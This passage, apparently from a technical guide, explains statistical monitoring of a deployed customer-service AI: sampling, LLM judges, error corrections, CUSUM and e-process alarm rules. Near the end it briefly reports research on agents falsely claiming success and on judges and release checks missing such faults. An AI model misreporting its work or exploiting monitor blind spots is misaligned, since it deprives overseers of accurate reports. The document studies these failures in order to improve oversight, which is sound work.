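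This may explain a disagreement between two studies of active testing, in which a model guides the choice of items to label. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reported that a small model could guide the choice well. Liu and colleagues adapted the method to longer generated answers and found it no better than uniform sampling on any of their benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights on individual items. When the small model is confident about a question that the larger model gets wrong, the method rarely selects that question, and when it does, its weight dominates the estimate. Strata avoid this problem because all items in a stratum share one weight.

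Targeting can also be used only to find failures. Broadwater and Broadwater took prompts that had produced no failure in five attempts and ranked them by predicted risk. The riskiest 10% contained 25% of the prompts that later failed for one model and 19% for another, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. Most of the prompts that later failed were therefore outside the riskiest 10%, and the researchers did not test the method on production traffic. They also warn against treating the failure rate in a targeted set as the rate for the whole population. The shop could repair failures found this way, but it should leave them out of its monitored rate unless it knows the selection probabilities.

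### Pinterest's daily system

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has run a risk-weighted sampling system every day for more than a year to measure the share of views that go to policy-violating content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in detail. It samples content that users post, not language-model outputs. A language model is used only to label whether each sampled item breaks a written policy.

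Each item receives a sampling weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views that day and s is a risk score from existing safety models. Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1, so the weight is roughly views times risk. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero, and items without a risk score receive a typical one. The selection probability p is the item's weight divided by the sum of all weights. With Y equal to 1 for a violation, the estimate is

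Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

where the sums run over the sampled items. The risk score affects only which items the system selects, and dividing by p removes its influence on the expected result.

To warn of extreme weights, Pinterest reports an effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a = C/p. It equals the number of labels when all values of a are equal, and falls when a few items have much larger values than the rest. For the shop's lopsided sample of 980 and 20, it is about 25.

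Across three policy areas, risk weighting raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone. A simulation varied γ, which controls how strongly sampling relies on the risk score. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few items dominated the estimate. When the researchers made the risk score much less accurate, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but its interval widened by 63%. The effective sample size hardly changed despite this loss of precision, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations in each sample.

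To decide when to send an alert, Pinterest averages its daily estimates over each week and compares the averages for two weeks. The smallest relative change it can reliably detect is about 0.76 × h/θ, where h is half the width of a day's 95% confidence interval and θ is the usual rate. In three policy areas, daily budgets of 50,000, 100,000 and 10,000 labels give detectable changes of 6.0%, 6.5% and 5.0% of the mean, respectively. The areas differ in how common violations are and how good the risk model is. When a weekly shift exceeds an area's threshold, the system alerts the responsible employee. Staff then relabel the same items and have experts review the most influential violations before accepting the change as real. The formula gives a best case because errors on neighbouring days may be correlated, so Pinterest also checks its thresholds against past data.

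Dobi and colleagues report that model labelling cut the cost per 1,000 labels by about 95% compared with human review. It also cut the delay about fifteenfold, from days or weeks to less than 24 hours, and made it possible to measure daily instead of monthly or quarterly. These relative figures come from the company itself, which keeps the actual violation rates confidential.

The shop can use the same sampling mathematics and store each item's selection probability, as Pinterest does. With 1,000 uniformly sampled scores a day, the daily confidence interval is about ±1.35 percentage points. By Pinterest's rule, the shop could then detect a weekly change of about a fifth of the mean, from 5% to 6%, which is close to the earlier calculation. Each conversation normally has only one customer, so the shop would weight its sample by risk score alone, without view counts. It would also need a risk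 score for wrong answers, which may be harder to build than one for prohibited images. For these reasons, Pinterest's gains can't be used to predict the shop's.

### Scoring everything

If judges are cheap enough, the shop could score every conversation instead of a sample. At the judge prices given earlier, scoring all 100,000 conversations would cost from $156 a day, if they are short, to $5,000 a day. Full scoring removes sampling error, covers small strata and gives every anomaly a chance of being detected.

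Scoring more outputs does not remove the judge's errors. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 3% of sound answers. Across all of the shop's traffic, it would flag 4,000 real failures and 2,850 sound answers, for a reported failure rate of 6.85% when the true rate is 5%. A sample of 1,000 would give the same wrong figure, give or take 1.6 points. A judge update that raised the 3% to 4% would add almost a point to the reported rate. Corrections for known judge errors exist, but they depend on human labels.

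Dobi and colleagues ran into this limit at Pinterest. They attribute day-to-day variation in many policy areas more to labelling quality and changes in the mix of content than to sampling error. Where labelling quality is the limit, they found that adding labels alone does not make the measurement more trustworthy.

Averaging repeated scores of the same answer reduces random error but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes using repeat calls on the answers whose scores vary most.

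Different judges tend to make the same errors, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared the combined answers of 32 models with the spread of human answers on three language tasks. The panel's error matched that of only 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human answers per item. Their projection suggests that more judges of the same kind would add almost nothing.

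### Choosing outputs for people to label

Human labels therefore stay scarce even when judge scores cost almost nothing. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies methods that use a few human labels to correct many judge scores. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the required human labels by more than half. A judge with access to the payment records may have information the assistant lacked, so this limit need not apply to every check.

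The saving depends on the correlation between judge and human scores, and rare failures keep that correlation low. The judge in the example agrees with people on 96% of conversations, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 95%. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, even unlimited scores from this judge would only reduce the human labels needed from 1,000 to about 560. *The RAT* (2026) reports an experiment in which a judge often passed bad answers, and large numbers of its labels could not replace even a modest number of human ones.

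Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate how many outputs people should label. Their estimate starts with the judge's score G for every output. If a person also gives a score H, with selection probability π, they add (H − G)/π. By the same reasoning as before, the expected correction is H − G, so the average is unbiased. The cheapest fixed share for people to label is

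π = √[(judge cost / human cost) × M / (V − M)]

where M is the mean squared difference between judge and human scores and V is the variance of the human scores. For the example judge, M is 0.0385 and V is 0.0475. If a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge's, people should label about 21% of the outputs that the judge scores. A judge with half as many errors would lower this to 8%. If the judge were wrong on more than about 4.7% of outputs, this method would do best to ignore it and rely on people.

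Human review is more useful for outputs that the judge is likely to get wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of human review should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a threshold above which people label everything. If the expected squared error is four times as high for delivery questions as for others, people should label twice the share of delivery questions. The shop doesn't know these errors in advance, so it has to estimate them from an initial set of human labels, and poor estimates reduce the gain.

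Which outputs are best to label also depends on what the labels are for. *Metric Match* (2026) selects outputs to label in order to estimate how reliable a judge is, and its estimates had 18.7% less error on average than those based on randomly selected outputs. If the labels are used to monitor the failure rate, outputs on which the judge seems certain must still have some chance of human review.

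## When a change in the score should raise an alarm

If 62 of the shop's 1,000 sampled conversations fail on Tuesday instead of the usual 50 or so, the assistant may have gotten worse, or the shop may have drawn an unlucky sample. An alarm rule sets in advance how much evidence of a change is enough to call an engineer.

### Why repeated tests give false alarms

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. That rate applies to a single test with a sample size chosen beforehand. A monitor tests again whenever new scores arrive, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a team tests each day's sample separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

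Tests on accumulating data overlap, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than with independent tests, but it still grows. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) reports how often a 5% test finds a false difference between two equally good treatments. This happens in 14% of trials if researchers run the test five times, 19% if they run it ten times, 37% for 100 times and 53% for 1,000, and the rate approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

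Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tested an ordinary confidence bound on simulated streams with a constant success rate. The bound met its 10% error target when they checked it once, but not when they recomputed it as data arrived. Live monitors have the same weakness. In an experiment by Li, a rolling test gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams.

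The obvious fix is to divide the 5% among all the planned tests. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because successive tests share most of their data. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that it makes real changes much harder to detect.

### False alarms against delay

An alarm rule's average run length is the average number of outputs scored before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Its detection delay is the number scored between a real change and the alarm. Requiring more evidence before raising an alarm makes false alarms less frequent but also delays the detection of real changes.

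A false alarm makes an engineer spend some hours reading traces that have nothing wrong with them. If the failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, each hour of delay in raising the alarm means about 200 more failed customer conversations. The shop also has to decide which changes matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas separate harmful shifts from benign ones by setting a tolerance, so that a rise from 5% to 5.3%, for instance, would not justify an alarm even if the shop were certain it had happened.

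### A fixed threshold on a rolling average

After each new score, the shop computes the failure rate over the latest 1,000 scored conversations and raises an alarm if it reaches 7%. If the underlying failure rate stays at 5%, this rule gives a false alarm about once every six weeks.

If the true failure rate jumps to 10%, each new conversation adds an average of 0.1 failures to the window, and each old one that drops out removes an average of 0.05. The count then rises by about 0.05 per conversation, so it takes about 400 conversations, or ten hours, to go from 50 to 70. A shorter window would fill with new conversations sooner, but its average would fluctuate more, so the shop would have to raise the threshold.

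### The cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule in 1954. Bourazas explains in lecture slides on process control that a running total can reveal a small, persistent shift much sooner than checking each point alone, which ignores the recent history.

The shop's version starts at zero. Each scored conversation subtracts 0.072 from the total, and each failure also adds 1. If the total falls below zero, the shop resets it to zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 8.

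The amount subtracted lies between the two failure rates the rule must distinguish. It equals ln(0.95/0.90) / [ln(0.10/0.05) + ln(0.95/0.90)]. At a 5% failure rate, the total falls by an average of 0.022 per conversation and keeps returning to zero. At 10%, it rises by an average of 0.028. With the limit at 8, the shop can expect about one false alarm a month and a delay of about 250 conversations, or six hours. The rolling average takes longer at a similar rate of false alarms.

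### The e-process

An e-process is a running bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The shop starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After scoring each conversation, the shop multiplies the stake by the probability of that result at a 10% failure rate, divided by its probability at a 5% failure rate. A failure doubles the stake (0.10/0.05), and a pass multiplies it by about 0.947 (0.90/0.95).

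If the failure rate is still 5%, the bet is fair. The average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 0.10 + 0.90 = 1, so the expected value stays at 1 no matter how long the shop continues. It follows that at most one unchanged stream in 20 ever reaches a value of 20. If more did, the shop could stop each bet at that point and have more than 1 on average, which is impossible with a fair bet. Ville's inequality is the general result that, if nothing has changed, the chance that the value ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With the alarm at 20, the shop can check after every conversation for years, and the chance of ever seeing a false alarm is still at most 5%.

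After 30 conversations, six of them failures, the value is 2⁶ × 0.947²⁴, or about 17, and one more failure raises the alarm. The typical delay is easier to find by adding logarithms than by multiplying. If the true failure rate is 10%, the logarithm of the value grows by an average of 0.10 × ln 2 + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) = 0.0207 per conversation. The alarm sounds when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or 3.00, which takes about 3.00/0.0207 = 145 scored outputs, or three and a half hours. The actual average delay is slightly longer because the value usually jumps past 20.

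Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the limit, a higher limit adds relatively little delay. Raising it from 20 to 200 cuts the permitted chance of a false alarm from 5% to 0.5% and delays the alarm by only about 110 more conversations.

The bet works best for the change it was designed to find. If the true rate is below about 7.2%, the bet's value tends to shrink, so the shop might never detect a rise from 5% to 7%. A bet on 7% would detect that rise after about 800 conversations, but it would take about 210 to detect a rise to 10%. The shop can split its stake between the two bets and monitor the total, which is still a fair bet. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) uses such mixtures when the size of the change is unknown.

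The figure of 145 assumes that the failure rate is already 10% when the bet begins. The bet loses value while the assistant is healthy. After one ordinary day, its value is typically below one ten-millionth. After 30 such days, the value would take about 24 days of doubled failures to reach 20. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) likewise derives a worst-case delay that grows the later the change comes.

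The remedy is to restart the bet at 1 whenever its value falls below 1. Shin and colleagues show that Page's rule does this, since the shop's cumulative sum is the rescaled logarithm of the restarted bet. Restarting keeps the delay short whenever the change comes, but it weakens the guarantee, which now caps how often false alarms occur instead of the chance that one ever occurs. A limit of 20 would then give a false alarm almost every day.

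Shin and colleagues prove that if a restarted bet has a limit of 30,000, it takes at least 30,000 outputs on average to raise a false alarm, which is a month of outputs for the shop. The proof requires only that each bet is fair or unfavourable given the past, so the outputs need not be independent and the failure rate need not be constant. The detection delay is about 460 conversations. If the shop knows the normal failure rate is a steady 5%, a limit of 400 also gives one false alarm a month, and the method is then the cumulative sum with a limit of 8.

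Li compared an e-process with a calibrated version of Page's cumulative-sum method on the same streams of judge scores. Both kept false alarms below 10%. The e-process detected a small real change in scoring in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on another, compared with 8% and 40% for the cumulative-sum method. Because the two methods are closely related, much of the gap probably comes from how each was set up, and the result does not show that cumulative sums are worse in general.

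### Monitoring with few human labels

The shop could apply these rules to human verdicts, but people read only a small part of the sample. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a few human labels to correct many labels made by a model, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do. They raise an alarm when a lower bound on the live error rate exceeds an upper bound on the baseline error rate by more than a set tolerance, and the lower bound remains valid however often they check it.

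A test of the combined method used a small language model that answered benchmark questions, with one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled items per step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500 on average, compared with about step 530 for human labels alone. With a stronger labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450. False alarms stayed below the target in simulations without a harmful change. The gain was modest, and the test used questions with known answers.

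### When the assumptions fail

**Daily and weekly cycles.** Suppose 4% of the shop's conversations fail on weekdays and 7.5% at weekends, when the courier's offices are closed. The weekly average is 5%, but the cumulative sum would raise an alarm on most weekends. The shop can avoid this by using separate baselines for weekdays and weekends.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead monitor the average failure rate since monitoring began. Ordinary weekdays can then offset a bad weekend, but earlier good days can also hide a real decline. After 100 days at 5%, a jump to 10% would take 25 days to raise the average to 6%. The test by Timans and colleagues checks whether the expected failure rate, given everything observed so far, stays below the limit at every step. This condition fails as soon as the expected rate exceeds the limit, even if that happens only on the weekend of a normal week.

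**Correlated turns.** If the assistant misreads an order number in its first reply, its next four replies may also be wrong. A shop that scored each reply separately would then double its e-process five times, from 1 to 32, and one conversation would set off the alarm. The bet is unfair because a reply that follows a failure has far more than a 5% chance of failing. Scoring each conversation once avoids this. Xie (2026) similarly argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* for treating the whole interaction as the unit of analysis.

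Separate conversations can still be related, for example when one customer returns several times. The operator often cannot rule out other links, because independence is impossible to verify through a closed model's interface. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) note in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* that this is true even for runs in separate sessions.

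Timans and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers repeated checks of one stream, not many streams at once. If the shop ran 20 independent e-processes, one per topic, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of streams, which here raises each limit from 20 to 400. Li applies the same correction across every combination of rubric and topic. With five rubrics, six topics and a permitted error of 10%, each limit is 30/0.1 = 300.

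With the correction, the shop takes 290 scored conversations instead of 145 to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. In a stratum with 50 scores a day, collecting 290 takes almost six days. This is a reason to monitor a few important strata, or to score more conversations in them, instead of creating a stratum for every product.

The shop's normal failure rate of 5% is an estimate. With 50 failures in 1,000 baseline conversations, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.7% and 6.5%. If it is 6%, the chance that the e-process ever raises a false alarm is about 20% instead of 5%. To allow for this uncertainty, Podkopaev and Ramdas compare live results with an upper bound on the baseline rate. If the shop tested 6.5% against 10%, the delay would grow from 145 conversations to about 340. A longer baseline period would shorten the delay.

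More baseline data will not help if the rate was never stable, and OpenAI has found large variation within one deployment. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found in simulations that a fixed baseline gave repeated false alarms under natural drift, while a rolling one could miss a slow decline. If the shop's failure rate rose by 0.1 percentage points a week, it would double within a year without differing much from the previous month's. The shop can use a rolling baseline to detect sudden faults and also compare each month with a fixed reference period to detect gradual change. People will have to judge whether a gradual change is harmful.

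### What the guarantee leaves out

Ville's inequality limits false alarms, but it does not guarantee that the shop will detect a real decline, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the answers are good. An alarm doesn't identify the cause either. Xie lists possible responses, including human review, a fallback system and suspension of the affected feature, and notes that earlier guarantees may have to be rebuilt after a change.

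The most serious problem is that the score may not reflect the quality it stands for. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that a statistically valid detector may miss errors in meaning unless its labels and its definition of "no change" are appropriate.

A judge with steady errors mainly delays the alarm. The example judge that measures a true failure rate of 5% as 6.85% would measure 10% as 10.7%. If the shop set its baseline from the same judge's scores, the e-process would need about 300 conversations instead of 145, and its false-alarm guarantee would still hold.

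A judge that cannot recognise the new failure is worse. If the shop shortens its return period but the assistant and the judge both still have the old policy, the judge passes every wrong answer about returns. The measured failure rate does not change, so the e-process raises no alarm, even though the theorem's guarantee still holds.

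## Testing automated judges against human reviewers

To find out what its judge misses, the shop needs people to label some of the same conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing their labels with the verdicts gives the judge's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and specificity (the share of sound outputs it passes).

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Teams often report the share of outputs on which the judge and human reviewers agree. When 5% of outputs fail, a judge that passes everything agrees with reviewers almost as often as the example judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. When 1% fail, the judge that passes everything agrees more often, 99% of the time against 96.8%.

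Matching averages can also mislead. When the true failure rate is 13%, the example judge's missed failures and false alarms cancel out, so it reports the right rate despite missing one failure in five. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that any judge that makes both kinds of error has a true failure rate at which they cancel out. The judge reports too many failures when the true rate is below that point and too few when it is above.

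Reliability statistics from educational testing can depend more on the set of responses being judged than on the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports nearly the same coefficient for the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.5223) as for error-free labels of the same responses (0.5231).

A judge's sensitivity means little without its false-alarm rate on comparable outputs without faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk with a scripted agent that handled every request correctly, then inserted single faults into copies of its runs. Four of the six fault types, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. A judge built on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, was given only the request and the reply, and it flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on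 the type. The fault-free runs had identical replies, so the judge could not have detected the faults, and it flagged the fault-free runs just as often.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Let θ be the true failure rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the failures and a share 1 − Sp of the sound outputs, so the rate it reports is

r = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

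With 1% true failures, r = 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0080 + 0.0297 = 0.0377. The judge flags 3.8% of conversations, and about four in five of those flags are false. In the shop's daily sample of 1,000, it would flag about 38 conversations, including eight real failures, and miss two other failures.

If real failures double to 2%, r becomes 0.0160 + 0.0294 = 0.0454, so the reported rate rises by only about a fifth. The shop would need about 10,500 scored conversations per window to detect the doubling, by the sample-size formula given earlier, compared with 2,300 if the judge were perfect.

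Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it turns the reported 3.77% back into 0.0077/0.77, or 1%.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags sound outputs as often as failures. Dividing by J magnifies errors in the other numbers, especially when the judge is weak. If the shop believed that its judge wrongly failed 2% of sound outputs when the true rate was 3%, it would calculate a failure rate of 2.3% instead of 1%. If it believed the rate was 4%, it would calculate a negative failure rate.

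When failures are rare, specificity matters far more to this calculation than sensitivity. At a 1% failure rate, a small error in the assumed specificity distorts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives this ratio for a related method, and it also holds for the Rogan–Gladen formula.

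A random sample of 1,000 human-labeled outputs would include about 990 sound ones, enough to estimate the 3% false-alarm rate to within about 1.1 percentage points, but only about ten failures. If the judge caught eight of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.97. A team that wants to know what its judge misses has to find more failures for people to label, and it can't look for them only among the outputs the judge has flagged.

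### Prediction-powered inference

The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, described earlier, uses a correction called prediction-powered inference. It takes the judge's average score over a large sample and subtracts the judge's average error on a small random sample labelled by people, so it doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the judge flags 3.8% of conversations in the large sample, and flagged 2.8 percentage points more than people did in the labelled sample, the corrected estimate is 1%.

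A refined version, PPI++, controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge average on unlabelled outputs − judge average on labelled outputs)

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ = 0 and is the same as the plain method's when λ = 1. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. For the example judge, with plentiful judge scores, the best λ is about 0.57 when 5% of conversations fail, but only 0.21 when 1% fail.

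The table applies the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to the example judge. It compares 95% margins of error, in percentage points, with 1,000 random human labels and an unlimited number of judge scores.

| Method | 1% true failures | 5% true failures |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.62 | ±1.35 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.40 | ±1.52 |
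| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±1.09 | ±1.21 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±0.56 | ±1.01 |

At a 1% failure rate, the shop would do better to ignore the judge than to use the Rogan–Gladen correction or the plain method, and even PPI++ gains little.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a random labelled sample, PPI++ is at least as precise as the plain method, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They tested this with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. People's choices were available for a tenth of each dataset, fewer than 50 comparisons. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The judges had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46 on this task, which explains much of the difference.

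Lee and colleagues also found that, on Chatbot Arena, none of seven judges was good enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat using human labels alone, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

Rogan–Gladen does better than plain prediction-powered inference when the human labels are old. Suppose the shop labelled a sample when 5% of conversations failed and the judge flagged 6.85%. Later the true failure rate rises to 10% and the judge flags 10.7%. Plain prediction-powered inference would subtract the old difference of 1.85 points and estimate 8.85%. Rogan–Gladen would give (0.107 − 0.03)/0.77, or 10%. Lee and colleagues show that its estimate stays correct when the failure rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

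That condition can fail when the assistant switches to another model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Applying the correction with the same error rates for both models put Qwen ahead by 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded a tie. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

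The shop should therefore use PPI++ with a fresh random set of human labels whenever it can. It can use Rogan–Gladen between labelling rounds, but it will need new labels when the model version changes.

Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, and keep the error rates within ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, and by up to about 30% when they grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

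Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a failure rate is below a set limit. For the example judge, a true limit of 5% corresponds to a reported rate of 6.85%, and the test then lowers that threshold to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The test was less likely than prediction-powered methods to certify a system that met the limit, but it shows the operator which of the judge's errors is to blame. It would have performed much better if the error rates had been known exactly, so a good part of the loss in performance from using an imperfect judge comes from having to measure those rates.

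### The ordering agent

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared automated checks with human review for a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders in Southeast Asia. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms it. The study used a Singapore coffee brand's version, in English and Mandarin.

The conversations came from a script rather than from customers. The script generated them from 34 kinds of scenario, such as dietary restrictions, large groups and cancellations, and most had five to nine user turns.

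A judge gave each conversation a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a free-text note about a suspected bug. A separate release check did not use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed assertion. Human reviewers read the full conversations and the tool calls.

In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automated system had caught two (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 separate defects, none of which the release check had flagged. Zhang and colleagues attribute both results to the release check. Judging by the conversation numbers, however, the first batch appears to have been part of the second. The check failed none of the conversations in the second batch, so the two catches probably came from the judge's log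 of low scores.

The release check missed bad answers because nobody had connected it to a measure of quality. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 in which the agent responded and the judge noted a quality problem. A check like this has no sensitivity to bad answers and raises no false alarms about them, so its J is zero. The Rogan–Gladen formula then becomes zero divided by zero, and the check's report of no failures cannot be used to estimate the true rate of bad answers.

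The judge failed in a different way, by scoring problems under the wrong category. It wrote a bug note on 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the order confirmation, and the judge scored 113 of those under brand voice because the rubric had no suitable category. Across the whole study, reviewers confirmed 30 recurring problems, half of which were in areas the rubric didn't cover: keeping track of the order, respecting safeguards, recovering from a misunderstanding, and safety.

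Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often recognised the defects, and they propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the release check. That could cause many false alarms. They did not measure the judge's specificity, and it wrote notes on 57% of conversations, while two people who independently labelled 80 of the scripted conversations found defects in 19% and 11%. Some of that gap may be due to defects the people missed, since in seven of their eight disagreements one of them had missed a real defect.

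The percentages should not be applied to real customers. The script was deliberately written to produce many conversations with complications over several turns, which the automated checks handled worst, and the study covered one agent for one brand. The study does show that a monitoring system can report no failures while its own judge is recording problems. The shop can test for this by inserting a few known bad conversations and checking whether an alert reaches an engineer.

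### Failures spread over several turns

In one scripted conversation, the user asks what is in the cart, says they just remembered a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A polite confirmation looks fine by itself, so to detect the danger the judge has to take into account which items are in the cart, which of them contain dairy, and that the user mentioned the allergy after choosing them. In another conversation, the user says "just confirm my order" after asking two questions about caffeine, and the judge has to identify which earlier proposal the user is confirming.

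Some mistakes, such as answering in the wrong language, are visible in a single reply. Others are mismatches between turns, so the judge must track the order as it changes and check each reply against it. Zhang and colleagues rated their judge as moderately good at catching wrong-language replies but reported that it almost never caught a lost reference to an earlier proposal.

Later mistakes can also hide the original one. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied long agent runs in programming, computer use and science. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one.

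Researchers asked six judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the first mistake in each run. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on programming runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. The judges did better when they only had to decide whether a run had failed, but each one either flagged too many good runs or missed too many failures. A 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on human-labelled steps located mistakes better than the much larger judges. General ability was therefore not enough for this task, although newer models may do better.

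Giving a judge more information does not always make it more accurate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell agents' false claims of success from true ones. Each judge's score was the chance that it rated a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5. None of the five judge models scored above 0.65 on simulated customer-service tasks with any of the prompts tested. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification changed its score from 0.640 to 0.632. The judges tended to treat a long series of actions as evidence that the agent had finished the job.

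Specific instructions can help a great deal when the rules are clear. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, a small model could not detect hidden faults from the reply alone. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one against the written procedure, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 fault-free runs. It distinguished faulty runs from sound ones less well when it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply. The step-by-step judge was still poor at checking the reply itself. In tests with four invented promises, it caught one promise every time but flagged the other three in only one of 42 cases.

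These were short runs with artificial faults, so the perfect score is unlikely to carry over to open-ended conversations. Zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only about 55% of flags would be correct.

To make the judge's task more like the easy one, the shop can have software list the order, the refund status and any promises after each turn, and have the judge answer a separate question about each rule. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the judge such changes but have not tested this.

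### Noise and bias

Operators try to keep a judge's verdicts the same between runs by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, did both with GPT-4.1 and had it compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Repeating the run changed the winner, or whether there was a tie, on 21.2% of prompts. The average score moved by only about one point out of 100 because the changes mostly cancelled each other out. Changes were common in close comparisons and rare where the judge had a clear preference.

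Some judges are much noisier than others. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%. Gemini still ranked the top models in the same order in all ten runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that two older, smaller judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, flipped 13.6% of their verdicts on average. That test used closely matched answers and a higher temperature, so the result should not be generalized to current judges.

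All of these figures come from comparisons of two answers. The shop's judge applies a rule to one conversation, so it may be more or less stable than the judges in those comparisons. The shop can check this by scoring a few hundred conversations twice. If the shop estimates sensitivity and specificity from one verdict per conversation, the estimates already include any variation between runs. That variation matters more when the shop acts on individual verdicts, such as when it picks conversations for its curated test set.

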